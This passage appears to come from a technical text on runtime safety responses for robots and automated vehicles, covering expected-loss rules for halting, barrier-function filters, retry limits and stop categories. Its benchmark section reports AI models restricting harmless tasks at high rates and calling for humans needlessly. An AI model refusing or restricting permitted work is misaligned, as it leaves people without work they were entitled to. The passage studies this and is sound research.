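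Suppose the designer makes these estimates:

| Action | *L* | *C* | Total at *p* = 1% | Total at *p* = 10% | Total at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Adjust | 30 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Halt | 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

Continuing is best when *p* is 1%, adjusting when it is 10%, and halting when it is 50%. Continuing and adjusting have equal totals when 100*p* = 30*p* + 1, so *p* = 1/70, or about 1.4%. Adjusting and halting have equal totals when 30*p* + 1 = 2*p* + 8, so *p* = 7/28, or 25%. The machine should therefore adjust when *p* is between 1.4% and 25%.

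The width of this band depends heavily on the cost of halting. An arm bolted to a bench can stop and restart within seconds, so its halting cost might be 1.5. The upper limit then falls from 25% to about 1.8%, and the band almost disappears. At a cost of 1.4 it disappears completely, and the best response changes directly from continuing to halting. This is a good reason for a fixed arm to have few feedback actions. If a stop in a motorway lane has a cost of 29 or more, halting never beats adjusting, even when the hazard is certain. The designer should then look for a fallback with a lower cost, such as steering to the hard shoulder.

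Under this rule, the choice also depends on what the adjustment relies on. A car that slows down still relies on its position estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, slowing down might reduce the loss only from 100 to 90. Adjusting is then better than continuing only when *p* is above 10%, but halting is already better than adjusting when *p* is above 8%, so adjusting is never the best choice. An adjustment is more useful when it gives the machine time to halt later. If this reduces the loss from 30 to 5, the expected loss is 5*p* + 1 for adjusting and 2*p* + 8 for halting, so adjusting is better than halting at every probability. For example, it makes sense for a robot to slow down first for a distant person because it can still stop if the person comes closer.

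Estimates of *L* and *C* are usually rough, so it is worth varying them to see whether the response changes. If the loss after adjusting is 20, the upper limit of the band rises to 39%, and if it is 40, the limit falls to 18%. A condition with a *p* of 5% would get the same response in all these cases, but the response to one with a *p* of 25% would change, so better data is needed.

### When the rule fails

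The most serious problem is that the designer often can't estimate *p*. There may be no records of a rare hazard, or the machine may have moved to a building unlike the one where the team collected its data. Sometimes the evidence for *p* comes from the same sensor that may be broken. In these cases, a precise-looking value for *p* is worse than no value, because it hides the fact that the designer guessed.

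Alternatively, the designer can estimate a range for *p* and compare the actions at its worst point. With the original figures, if *p* is between 1% and 20%, the expected loss at 20% is 20 for continuing, 7 for adjusting and 8.4 for halting, so the machine should adjust. If the range goes up to 40%, the losses are 40, 13 and 8.8, and it should halt. If the designer knows nothing about *p*, the worst case is 100%, and halting is much better, with a loss of 10 against 31 for adjusting. But stopping when in doubt is good advice only where stopping itself causes little loss. On a motorway, halting might itself cause a loss of 40, which brings its worst-case total to 42 and makes adjusting the better choice.

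Dai and colleagues recommend this kind of worst-case reasoning for autonomous systems because rare situations can account for most of the total harm. They would base the width of the range on past periods of stress and report the ordinary and worst-case results together. Otherwise, a designer could justify almost any halt by widening the range.

The rule also allows convenience to outweigh injury. If a halt would delay enough deliveries, the rule can favour adjusting despite a small chance of a serious burn, a trade-off few people would accept if asked directly. Ferreira and Fallahi's design method avoids this by discarding every option that fails the safety requirements before comparing costs. A designer can do the same here by capping *p*·*L*. With a cap of 2, adjusting is no longer allowed once 30*p* exceeds 2, so the machine halts when *p* is above 6.7% instead of 25%. The designer still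 has to justify the cap, but an assessor can see it and challenge it.

### Stop by default or continue in a degraded mode

Designers disagree about what a machine should do by default when it can still operate but not as well as before. Some have it stop and others have it continue with reduced capability, unless there is a good reason to do otherwise.

The strongest case for stopping by default comes from factories. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid in a work area whose open side has a light curtain, beams that detect anything crossing them. If something breaks the beams, someone presses the emergency stop or communication fails, the robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays still until a person resets it. None of this requires an estimate of *p* or a judgement by a learned model. The robot also has a laser-based system that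 stops it for nearby obstacles, but the team left this out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or its independence from other parts.

A single response is also much easier to test. If each of a robot's five functions can either work or fail, there are 32 combinations, and the team needs evidence for every combination in which the robot may keep operating. The team also needs to test a stop in these combinations, but doesn't have to show that the robot can do useful work in them. Stopping by default also protects against faults the designer didn't anticipate, which a degraded mode isn't designed to handle.

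Frequent stops make a machine less useful in ordinary work, but the case for degraded operation is strongest on roads, where a stationary machine is also an obstacle. A car with a failing sensor may be safer if it drives slowly to the next exit than if it stops in its lane. In a more extreme example, the autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has a degraded mode between normal driving and an emergency stop. In that mode it lowers its speed limits and stays further from the limits of its grip. If several checks on its position and speed data fail at once, the car uses the most cautious of the modes they trigger.

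Continuing to operate can also be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin describe the risks of having a remote operator move a faulty car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. The connection could drop on the way, the car could swerve into the next lane and stop there, or other drivers could be surprised when the stationary car starts moving.

Continuing to operate after a fault also requires hardware that a team can't make up for with software later. According to Ferreira and Fallahi, a vehicle that has to keep driving after a fault may need different sensors, computers and power supplies from one that only has to stop. They therefore choose the response to each fault together with the hardware. In their computer model of an invented vehicle, the 15 best trade-offs used only seven different hardware changes, so the same change could appear with more than one policy for what happens after a fault.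 If a team designs a machine only to stop because that saves money, it rules out most degraded modes before anyone lists the conditions to monitor.

Much of the disagreement is about the harm a halt can do, which is small behind a light curtain and large on a motorway. The rest is about whether the team must prove that continuing is safe or that halting is necessary. It seems right to require proof that continuing is safe. A machine should have a degraded mode only for conditions in which the team has tested it, and any other loss of capability should lead to a halt. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend reducing a machine's autonomy if it cannot establish that continuing is safe. A degraded mode should also have a time or distance limit, so that a vehicle meant to drive slowly to the next exit does not keep driving all day. Where a halt would be dangerous, the team must also prove that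 the fallback is acceptable, or keep the machine out of that place.

### How well current AI models choose

A designer might prefer to let a general AI model look at the scene and decide what to do. Cui and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with EmbodiSafety, their benchmark of six response modes. Its 1,092 "snapshot" tasks each show one image and use every mode except "recover" and "escalate". Its 540 "trajectory" tasks each show two to eight images of a job in progress and use all six modes. The images come from AI-generated video because dangerous events are rare in robot recordings and unsafe to stage. A model passes a task only if it chooses the right mode, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step. Another AI model judges the explanations and proposals.

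To check the reference answers, three additional experts labelled a sample without seeing them. Their majority choice matched the reference in 94% of snapshots and 92% of trajectories. The table shows the trajectory results for four of the sixteen models and for a small model that the team trained on 40,000 safety examples.

| Model | Right mode | Whole decision right | Proceeded when it should have intervened | Restricted a harmless task |
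|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 62% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 57% | 7% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55% | 27% | 22% | 23% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B) | 15% | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B (the team's own) | 53% | 27% | 0% | 72% |

The strongest models rarely proceed when they should intervene, but they restrict many harmless tasks. RoboBrain, a model made for robots, proceeds almost every time. It chooses the right mode less often than a program that always answers "constrain", which would be right in 30% of trajectories.

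The distinction between recovering and escalating is closest to the choice between adjusting and halting, and models make errors in both directions. Claude Opus 5.5 called for a human in 22% of the cases that the robot could have handled without one. Qwen3.5-35B chose to recover in 85% of the cases that needed a human. Before training, the team's 4B model tried to recover in 53% of the cases that needed a human and called for one too early in 7% of recoverable cases. After training, it never tried to recover in cases that needed a human, but it called for one too early in 56% of recoverable cases.

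Models are also worse at designing an adjustment than at recognising that one is necessary. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly chose "constrain" and named the right risk, its proposed handling failed in 27% of trajectories, compared with none for "escalate". An adjustment must set specific limits that are strict enough, whereas a call for help has less detail to get wrong. Removing past images also reduced accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, another strong model, got 57% of whole decisions right with earlier images and 43% with only the latest one.

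The benchmark tests written decisions about generated scenes, so it doesn't measure whether a robot could carry them out in time. Its tasks are also harder than ordinary work, where most situations are clearly harmless. Even so, a model that chooses the wrong mode in more than a quarter of cases should not decide by itself when a robot halts. The designer can fix the response to each known condition in advance. The model can then request extra caution, such as a lower speed, for other situations, but it should not be able to cancel any halt.

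### The drink robot's five conditions

The table applies the five questions to the conditions from the robot's record.

| Condition | Affects what the adjustment relies on? | Harm before the adjustment works? | Severe or irreversible? | Adjustment already failed? | Dangerous to stop? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | No | No, at 6 m | Yes, a scald | No | No | Adjust |
| Camera frames stale | Yes | Possibly | Yes, a scald | No useful adjustment | No | Halt |
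| Grip slipping | No | Not usually | Yes, a scald | At the third slip | No, if gentle | Adjust twice, then halt |
| Battery low | Not at 30% | No | No | No | It blocks the corridor | Adjust |
| No progress | Unknown | No | Not as far as anyone knows | In effect, yes | It blocks the corridor | Halt |

When a person is nearby, the scanner, the wheels and the VLA all still work. The possible harm is severe, but the machine can still halt later.

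Stale camera frames should trigger a halt because any adjustment would leave the VLA steering by old images. Driving at half speed would reduce the error at first, but if the camera has frozen, the error would keep growing as the last image aged. The braking program doesn't use the cameras, so it can take over safely.

Tightening the grip takes 0.1 s and relies only on the fingertip sensor and the gripper. It often solves the problem, but if the cup is wet or the gripper pads are worn, more force may not help and could crush the cup. The limit of two attempts keeps the robot from squeezing harder and harder.

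A battery at 30% is a reason to change the robot's plans but not to halt it, since nothing has failed yet and a halted robot would block the corridor until someone moved it. The robot should halt at a much lower charge, when the motors and brakes might lose power, because the VLA and the braking program both need them. The record therefore needs a second battery condition with a lower threshold and a terminal action.

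"No progress" is the least clear of the five, since the robot hasn't identified why it is stuck and the designer can't give a reliable *p*. The VLA has already failed to find a way round in 30 s, which amounts to a failed adjustment. Halting also loses little because the delivery has already stalled. With a halting cost of 1.5, as for the fixed arm, even a 2% chance of a real hazard would justify halting.

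## Designing feedback actions

The designer has to specify what each feedback action changes, what must still work for the change to help, and what ends the action. The table lists six kinds of action, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Kind | What it changes | What must still work | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | The policy's inputs | At least one good sensor, and time to use it | The doubt is settled or time runs out |
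| Slow down | Speed and stopping distance | The policy's inputs, the speed measurement and the brakes | The condition stays clear for a set time |
| Restrict the workspace or disable a skill | The places or tasks open to the policy | The position estimate, and a limiter outside the policy | The area clears or someone repairs the fault |
| Correct the movement | Single commands | Obstacle positions, and a model of how the machine moves | The policy's own command is allowed again |
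| Replan | The steps or route to the goal | The planner, and a check that each step worked | The new plan succeeds or the attempts run out |
| Ask a question | The instruction, or a missing fact | A safe way to wait, and someone who can answer | An answer or a time limit |

### Gathering more information

A robot that is unsure what it sees can wait for the next image, turn its camera or look from a second angle, but a moving robot keeps getting closer while it looks. If the drink robot spends 0.5 s on a second look at a shape 6 m ahead without slowing, it and a walking person get 1.4 m closer to each other. The remaining 4.6 m is just enough for a gentle stop, which needs 4.42 m, but a third look would leave too little. Slowing down during the second look is therefore safer.

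Software can sometimes repair a bad image, but a wrong repair could be worse than none. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that tests a repair before the robot acts on it. The safeguard compares the motion in the camera images with the motion measured by the joint sensors. If the joints have moved but the picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably old. Depending on the fault, the safeguard prepares candidate images, such as one shifted to make up for a delay or one with a covered patch reconstructed using the last clean frame. It then runs the VLA on a candidate, and the robot uses the repair only if the resulting movements are smooth, plausible in size and consistent in direction.

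The team tested this on 40 simulated handling tasks with 50 runs each. Without any disturbance, the VLA succeeded in about 93% of runs.

| Disturbance | VLA alone | With ActFovea | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern covers part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% | 41.0 points |
| Images arrive three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% | 9.8 points |
| Movements drift off course | 83.1% | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

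Testing the resulting movements mattered for two of the three disturbances. Without the test, the gain for late images fell to 2.3 points, and results for drifting movements were slightly worse than with no safeguard. The test made almost no difference for covered images.

Yu and colleagues also tried simpler responses that ignore the type of fault. When the robot always took a new image after fewer actions, it succeeded in 89.9% of runs with drifting movements, almost as many as with ActFovea. With a covered image, however, the same response cut success from 49.3% to 32.4%. A cautious adjustment can therefore do harm when it doesn't match the fault. In these tests, the covering pattern appeared only after a clean start, so the safeguard had a good frame to copy. It would have no such frame if the lens were already dirty at start-up.

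### Slowing down

Halving a machine's speed cuts its braking distance and kinetic energy to a quarter and gives people more time to move away. Industrial robotics has a formal safety function for this, called *reduced speed*. It is mandatory under ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot applications and the cells that robots work in, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. The designer chooses a speed limit of at most 250 mm/s for the application. At that speed, a robot arm moves 12.5 cm in half a second, so someone standing next to it has a chance to step back.

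The cell must have a reduced-speed function. When this function is active, the robot can move at no more than 250 mm/s. By default, the function must meet performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or the similar rating SIL 2. The default for the emergency stop is one level lower, at c, because people routinely rely on reduced speed when they stand near a robot but seldom need the emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal in September 2026, so a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements that the standard covers.

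A related function in the same standard, speed and separation monitoring, adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from people. The drink robot's limit of 0.6 m/s works in a similar way. This is more than twice the industrial limit of 0.25 m/s, but the drink robot is a service robot in a corridor. At 0.25 m/s, it could stop gently in 0.14 m instead of 0.47 m, but it would take 80 s instead of 33 s to travel a 20 m corridor, and the drink would arrive colder.

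A program outside the VLA has to enforce the limit, because the network is not guaranteed to follow an instruction to drive slowly. This program must reduce the forward speed and the turning rate by the same factor. If the VLA commands 1.2 m/s forwards and a turning rate of 0.6 radians per second, the robot follows a curve with a radius of 2 m. Halving only the forward speed shrinks the radius to 1 m, and the robot may turn into the wall.

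### Restricting the workspace or disabling a skill

A restriction prevents the machine from doing some tasks or movements and lets it do the rest at normal speed. For example, a robot arm may stop reaching over the side of its bench where people are walking, and a robot with worn gripper pads may stop carrying hot drinks but continue to deliver post.

Disabling a skill is harder in a VLA than in older robots, where each skill was a separate program that a designer could switch off. A VLA is one network that produces every movement, and Liu and colleagues found that training a task out of such a network can be unreliable. Blocking the skill outside the network is more dependable, either by rejecting the instruction before it reaches the VLA or by limiting the hardware, for instance with a maximum arm extension. The VLA may still command movements beyond a hardware limit, so the robot can end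 up pushing against that limit until another rule intervenes.

The designer should also write the restrictions in advance. Even the strong models in Cui and colleagues' benchmark often failed to propose adequate ones, although an answer had to cover only half of the reference restrictions.

### Correcting movements with a control barrier function

A program can also check each command and change it only as much as safety requires. The most common method uses a *control barrier function*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019).

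Let *x* be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The *safe set* is all the states with

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

A machine that starts in this set should never leave it. The simplest rule would be that *h* may not fall when it is zero, but a filter that did nothing until then would have to stop the machine instantly. The control barrier condition therefore limits how fast *h* may fall everywhere:

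d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge. If an error puts the machine slightly outside the safe set, *h* is negative and the condition forces it to rise, which brings the machine back.

The rate d*h*/d*t* depends on the command *u*. Many machines follow the equation d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the machine moves without a command and *g* describes the effect of the command. For these machines, the condition is linear in *u*. The filter takes the command *u*₀ from the nominal policy and solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

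minimise ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

The solution is the allowed command closest to the policy's own, so *u*₀ passes through unchanged if it already satisfies the condition. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a robot's computer can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the machine in the safe set, provided *h* is not flat at the set's edge.

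In a one-dimensional example, the drink robot is driving at 1.2 m/s towards a cleaning trolley parked across the corridor, and should stay at least 0.5 m away from it. The designer sets *h* = gap − 0.5. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −*u* ≥ −0.5*h*, or *u* ≤ 0.5*h*. The VLA keeps commanding 1.2 m/s.

| Gap | *h* | Highest allowed speed | Speed sent to the wheels |
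|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4.0 | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.9 m | 2.4 | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.7 m | 1.2 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing until the gap is 2.9 m, and then slows the robot smoothly. The value of γ determines how hard the robot has to brake. While the filter is limiting the speed, *u* = γ*h*, so the speed falls at a rate of γ*u*. With γ = 0.5 and a starting speed of 1.2 m/s, the robot brakes at no more than 0.6 m/s², which is below the 0.8 m/s² that would spill the drink. With γ = 1, the filter would start later but need 1.2 m/s² and cause a spill. The calculation assumes that the wheels respond at once. The real robot responds after 0.4 s, so the filter should use the gap predicted for 0.4 s ahead, which can be up to 0.48 m shorter.

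**When no command is allowed.** If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks even when the robot stands still, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5*h* − 1.6. At a gap of 3.7 m, the highest allowed speed is zero. At smaller gaps the robot would have to reverse, and if it can't, the optimisation has no solution. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists this as one way runtime protection can fail, along with an incomplete specification, an old state estimate and a wrong model of the machine's motion. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, describes a filter with a slack variable, an extra term that lets the optimisation break the constraint slightly in return for a penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. If the constraint protects people, the robot should take a terminal action when the optimisation has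 no solution.

**Getting stuck.** In the last row of the table, the robot stops half a metre from the trolley and stays there, because the VLA keeps commanding it forwards and the filter keeps reducing the command to zero. The robot is safe but can't finish its task.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to solve this for robot arms. They started from AEGIS, a filter that *VLSA* (2025) introduced. AEGIS locates the most critical obstacle and, only if it finds a risk, corrects the VLA's movements with a barrier function. The new version uses the VLA's predicted sequence of actions to check whether the path ahead is blocked. If it is, the filter plans a detour with three points: one to enter it, one to leave it and one to rejoin the original path. The optimisation then favours commands that lead towards the next point,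 but the safety constraint still takes priority.

In simulation, the share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 47.2% to 49.7%. The gain is small, with only ten runs per task, and results were worse in one of the four groups of tasks. In the group with the largest gain, the share rose from 41% to 55%. Even with the detour, the arm collided with something in 31% of all runs. The constraint was mathematically strict, but its guarantee holds only for the filter's model of the scene, in which each obstacle is a smooth, egg-like shape at an estimated position.

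Corrections can also take a VLA into situations that its training didn't cover. If the filter pushes a robot 20 cm to the left, the robot may see the cup from an angle missing from every demonstration. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the model is familiar with more of the positions a filter might push the robot into. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the correction while the model is still generating its actions. These models refine a movement over several steps, so if the program corrects the movement between steps, the later steps can adapt.

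Barrier functions have also worked on a full-size aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew one on a modified F-16 fighter jet in 14 test scenarios over five flights. Their version mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's share rises smoothly from 0 to 100% as the aircraft approaches a limit. The aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and area in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The mixture is a feedback action until the backup's share reaches 100%, when it becomes a terminal action. The gradual transition avoids the jolt of a sudden switch, but it depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves, which engineers have for an F-16 but seldom for a gripper holding an unfamiliar object.

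### Replanning and asking a question

If no small change to a movement is enough, the machine may need different steps. A planner can choose them, but its input must include the reason the first plan failed. If a program only blocks a forbidden action, a language model that plans the robot's steps is likely to generate a similar action next time, because its input has not changed.

An early solution reported the broken rule to the planner. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues let a person write safety rules in plain English. A language model translated each rule into temporal logic, and an expert checked the formula. The system then turned the formulas into a state machine that checked every action the planner proposed. The system removed any action that broke a rule, and a language model added an explanation to the planner's input.

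In one example, a robot in a kitchen has to reach the toilet. The rules require it to enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposes walking to the bathroom. The system rejects this and explains the second rule, so the planner proposes the living room. The system rejects that too and explains the first rule. The planner then proposes the bedroom, and the rest of the plan follows in the right order. The state machine determines whether an action is allowed, and the language model only explains the decision, so a poor explanation may waste time but can't permit a forbidden action. The method depends on the robot having correct information about which room it is in and what each action will do.

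Later work found that planners also need to know whether their last action worked. *PhyAgentOS* describes a gripper that closes on empty air while every part of the software reports success. Its remedy is a separate verifier that examines the evidence and returns "success", "failure" or "replan". In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models 870 simulated household tasks in which the models had to judge the result of each action from images. Telling the models whether their last action had worked raised the success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points. Giving them the true states of all visible objects added only 2 to 4 points.

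A new plan may also need a better starting position. If the planner in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* finds no permitted action, the robot stops and backs up to the last position where it had one, and the planner tries again from there.

Sometimes the robot needs information that it can't get from the scene. If someone asks the drink robot to take a coffee "to Anna" and two people called Anna work there, it has to ask which one. The VLA stays in control while the robot waits, so the question is a feedback action. Current models differ widely in whether they ask. In the multi-image tasks where Cui and colleagues considered a question necessary, GPT-6 Astra chose a response other than asking in 8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11% and Qwen3.5-35B in 88%. If nobody answers within a set time, the robot should fall back on a cautious default and never treat silence as a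 yes.

### Endless retries

A machine can repeat the same failed adjustment indefinitely. In Wei and colleagues' tests, about a third of failed runs contained at least three identical actions in a row. This still happened in about a quarter of failed runs when the models had information on whether each action had worked, so that information alone doesn't solve the problem.

The usual remedy is a retry limit. Suppose that 90% of the drink robot's cup slips have a passing cause, such as a jolt, and that a tighter grip then works 80% of the time. In the other 10%, the gripper pads are worn and a tighter grip never works. The first attempt has a 72% chance of success. If it fails, worn pads become more likely, and the second attempt has a 51% chance. After two failures, the probability of worn pads is 74%, and a third attempt has only a 21% chance. This supports the robot's rule of tightening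 twice and then halting.

The count should cover the whole delivery. If it reset whenever the cup stopped moving, the robot could tighten its grip twenty times in one delivery without reaching the limit.

Reaching a limit can trigger a different action instead of an immediate halt. Wei and colleagues built a controller that caps how many times a robot may search a room or try to recover from a single failure. At the cap, the controller removes some of the available actions and prompts the model for a different one. With one model, the controller alone raised success by 3.9 percentage points. A memory for evidence and a check on each action's result added 5.4 points without the controller, but all three together added 18.8. Without the controller, the extra checking made the robot so cautious that it used up its allowed number of actions in 56% of runs, compared with 36% with the controller.

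### Oscillation between modes

The drink robot's speed limit starts at 6 m but ends only at 7 m, which keeps the limit from repeatedly switching on and off. Engineers call this use of different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode *hysteresis*. The 1 m gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the scanner's error. A wider gap prevents more switching but also keeps the robot slow for longer than necessary.

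Hysteresis can fail if the adjustment changes the measured value. Suppose the designer had defined the condition as "the trolley is less than 4 s away". At 1.2 m/s, this becomes true at 4.8 m. By the time the robot has slowed to 0.6 m/s, the trolley is about 3.6 m away, which is 6 s at the new speed. The speed limit would then end at once, even if it were set to end only above 5 s, and the robot would speed up and trigger it again. A threshold based on distance avoids this, because slowing down doesn't move the trolley further away.

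The exit condition may also need more evidence than the entry condition. In ActFovea, the safeguard holds the robot still after a single strong sign that the camera is repeating an old image, but ends the hold only after receiving enough fresh images.

### Adjustments that hide a worsening fault

A feedback action that works well can hide the fault that triggers it. Suppose the drink robot lowers its speed whenever a wheel motor gets hotter than 70 °C. As a bearing wears out, the motor heats up more often, but the lower speed always cools it before it reaches a dangerous temperature, so no other monitor reacts. The robot spends 5% of its driving time at the lower speed in the first month and 40% in the third, and then the bearing seizes during a delivery.

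The temperature record looks normal throughout, but the record of adjustments shows the fault clearly. As with the weekly count of grip slips, the designer can set a threshold for how much the robot uses the adjustment. For example, the robot could request maintenance after spending more than 15% of a week's driving time at the lower speed.

A barrier filter's corrections are easy to measure, because each is the numerical difference between the VLA's command and the corrected one. If the average correction doubles over a month in a corridor that hasn't changed, the scanner may have shifted or a wheel may be dragging. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each step of its fallback ladder alongside its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time.

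### Turning repeated feedback into a terminal action

Each feedback action needs a rule for when it has failed and the machine must halt. The drink robot could use these rules:

| Feedback action | The robot halts if |
|---|---|
| Speed limit near a person | Its speed is still above 0.6 m/s after 1.15 s |
| Tighter grip | The cup slips a third time in one delivery |
| Barrier filter | No allowed command exists |
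| New route | It is less than 1 m closer to its goal after 30 s |
| Question | Nobody answers within 20 s |

The first rule allows no second attempt because a robot that doesn't slow down on command may have a brake fault, and a person is already close. Under these rules, only failures count towards a halt. In a busy corridor, the speed limit might be triggered fifty times a day, but the robot doesn't need to halt if the limit works every time.

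If each type of adjustment has its own limit, a robot could try a new route, ask a question, tighten its grip and try another route without reaching any of them. A shared limit prevents this, for instance by halting the robot after three failed adjustments of any kind in one delivery. The counter should run outside the VLA and keep its count when the software restarts. Otherwise, a robot that crashes after every second failure would never halt.

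A robot that can pause still needs a rule for ending the task. Yu and colleagues tested a simple safeguard that paused the robot whenever its images were old. When the camera froze permanently, this safeguard kept the robot paused at about 97% of its checks but never ended the task, so the robot would have remained ready to move again. When the images were only slightly late, it paused the robot so often that the robot never completed a task. ActFovea safely ended all 2,000 runs with a frozen camera, after an average of two more small movements. With its stopping rule switched off, the robot made an average of 259 more movements based on a picture that no longer matched the scene.

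## Choosing the terminal action for each kind of machine

No single way of stopping is safe for every machine, so the designer has to choose a safe fallback for each kind. When the camera froze, ActFovea could safely end the run by keeping a simulated arm still, but a drone that switched off its motors for the same reason would fall.

A crude question is a good start: what happens if everything switches off right now?

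| Machine | If all power goes off | Usual terminal action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes lock the joints, but some grippers let go | Controlled stop, with or without power afterwards |
| Road vehicle | It rolls on, with nothing steering it | Brake to a stop in the lane or on the shoulder |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | Hover, fly home or land |
| Legged robot | It collapses | Reach a balanced stance, sit or kneel, then power off |
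| Robot holding a person | It may drop them | Support them, set them down, then stop |

The less stable a machine is without power, the more of it has to keep working during its terminal action.

### Fixed arms

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* and *Glossary* describe how these categories work on the company's arms. The categories describe how the machine stops, but the designer decides what happens to the load, so the last column is based on how grippers work.

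| Stop category | What the arm does | What happens to a held load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | It gets the hardest jolt, and a gripper that needs power may let go while the arm is still moving |
| 1 | Stops under control along its path, then loses power | It gets a gentler jolt, but the gripper may let go after the stop |
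| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power, while the safety system checks that it stays still | The gripper holds it for as long as the power lasts |

The jolt of a sudden stop can itself make a machine drop its load. Suppose an arm is lowering a 5 kg part with a suction cup that can carry 80 N. At rest, the part pulls on the cup with 49 N. While the arm brakes its downward movement at a rate *a*, the cup has to carry *m*(*g* + *a*). The part stays on at 3 m/s², which requires 64 N, but comes off at 8 m/s², which requires 89 N, even if the suction keeps working.

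An emergency stop and a protective stop differ in their purpose and in what triggers them. On a Universal Robots arm, a person triggers the emergency stop by pressing the red button. This is a category 1 stop, and the company warns against using it as part of the daily routine. A light curtain or safety scanner typically triggers a safeguard stop, which is category 2, and the arm can resume with or without a manual reset. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, it makes a category 1 or 0 stop. The company's FAQ lists "protective stop" under category 2, but its glossary uses the term for a category 0 stop, so a designer should write down the category number.

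For an arm controlled by a learned policy, a category 2 stop is a reasonable default. When a VLA produces nonsense, the motors, joint sensors and low-level controllers usually still work and can hold the arm and its load in place. If the fault is in those parts, the arm can't rely on them to hold position and needs a category 1 or 0 stop.

Whichever category the designer picks, the gripper should keep its grip without power, for example with a spring that closes it. But if the gripper has closed on someone's hand, a person nearby needs a way to open it manually without waiting for the arm to restart.

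### Road vehicles

A car's terminal action is a minimal risk manoeuvre. The 2024 ISO standard for these manoeuvres distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. Stops in a traffic lane include the straight stop, in which the car only brakes, and the stop in which it also steers to stay in its lane.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Straight ahead, which on a bend may be outside its lane |
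| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and the car's position in the lane | In its lane, in the way of traffic |
| Shoulder stop | All of these, a view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder | Beside the traffic |

The straight stop needs the least equipment, but it works badly at speed. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 112.5 m to stop. If it goes straight on while the road bends with radius *R*, it drifts about *s*²/(2*R*) from its lane over a distance *s*. On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 m, that is 6.3 m, or nearly two lanes. At 50 km/h on the same bend, the car stops in 24 m and drifts only 0.3 m. A straight stop is therefore a sensible last resort for a slow shuttle, but a motorway car needs steering that still works after a fault.

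The ISO standard also covers changes from one type to another during the manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder would need such a change if its rear radar failed before it crossed the next lane.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The 2022 text calls for the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. It must also signal its actions to passengers and other road users, for instance with hazard lights. Because the text specifies only the "safest possible place", the vehicle has to choose between stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder, using whatever sensors still work.

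The Commission's regulation has a new consolidated version dated 24 March 2026. According to the recitals of a 2026 European Union act, driverless vehicles have been able to enter the market since 2022 through a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

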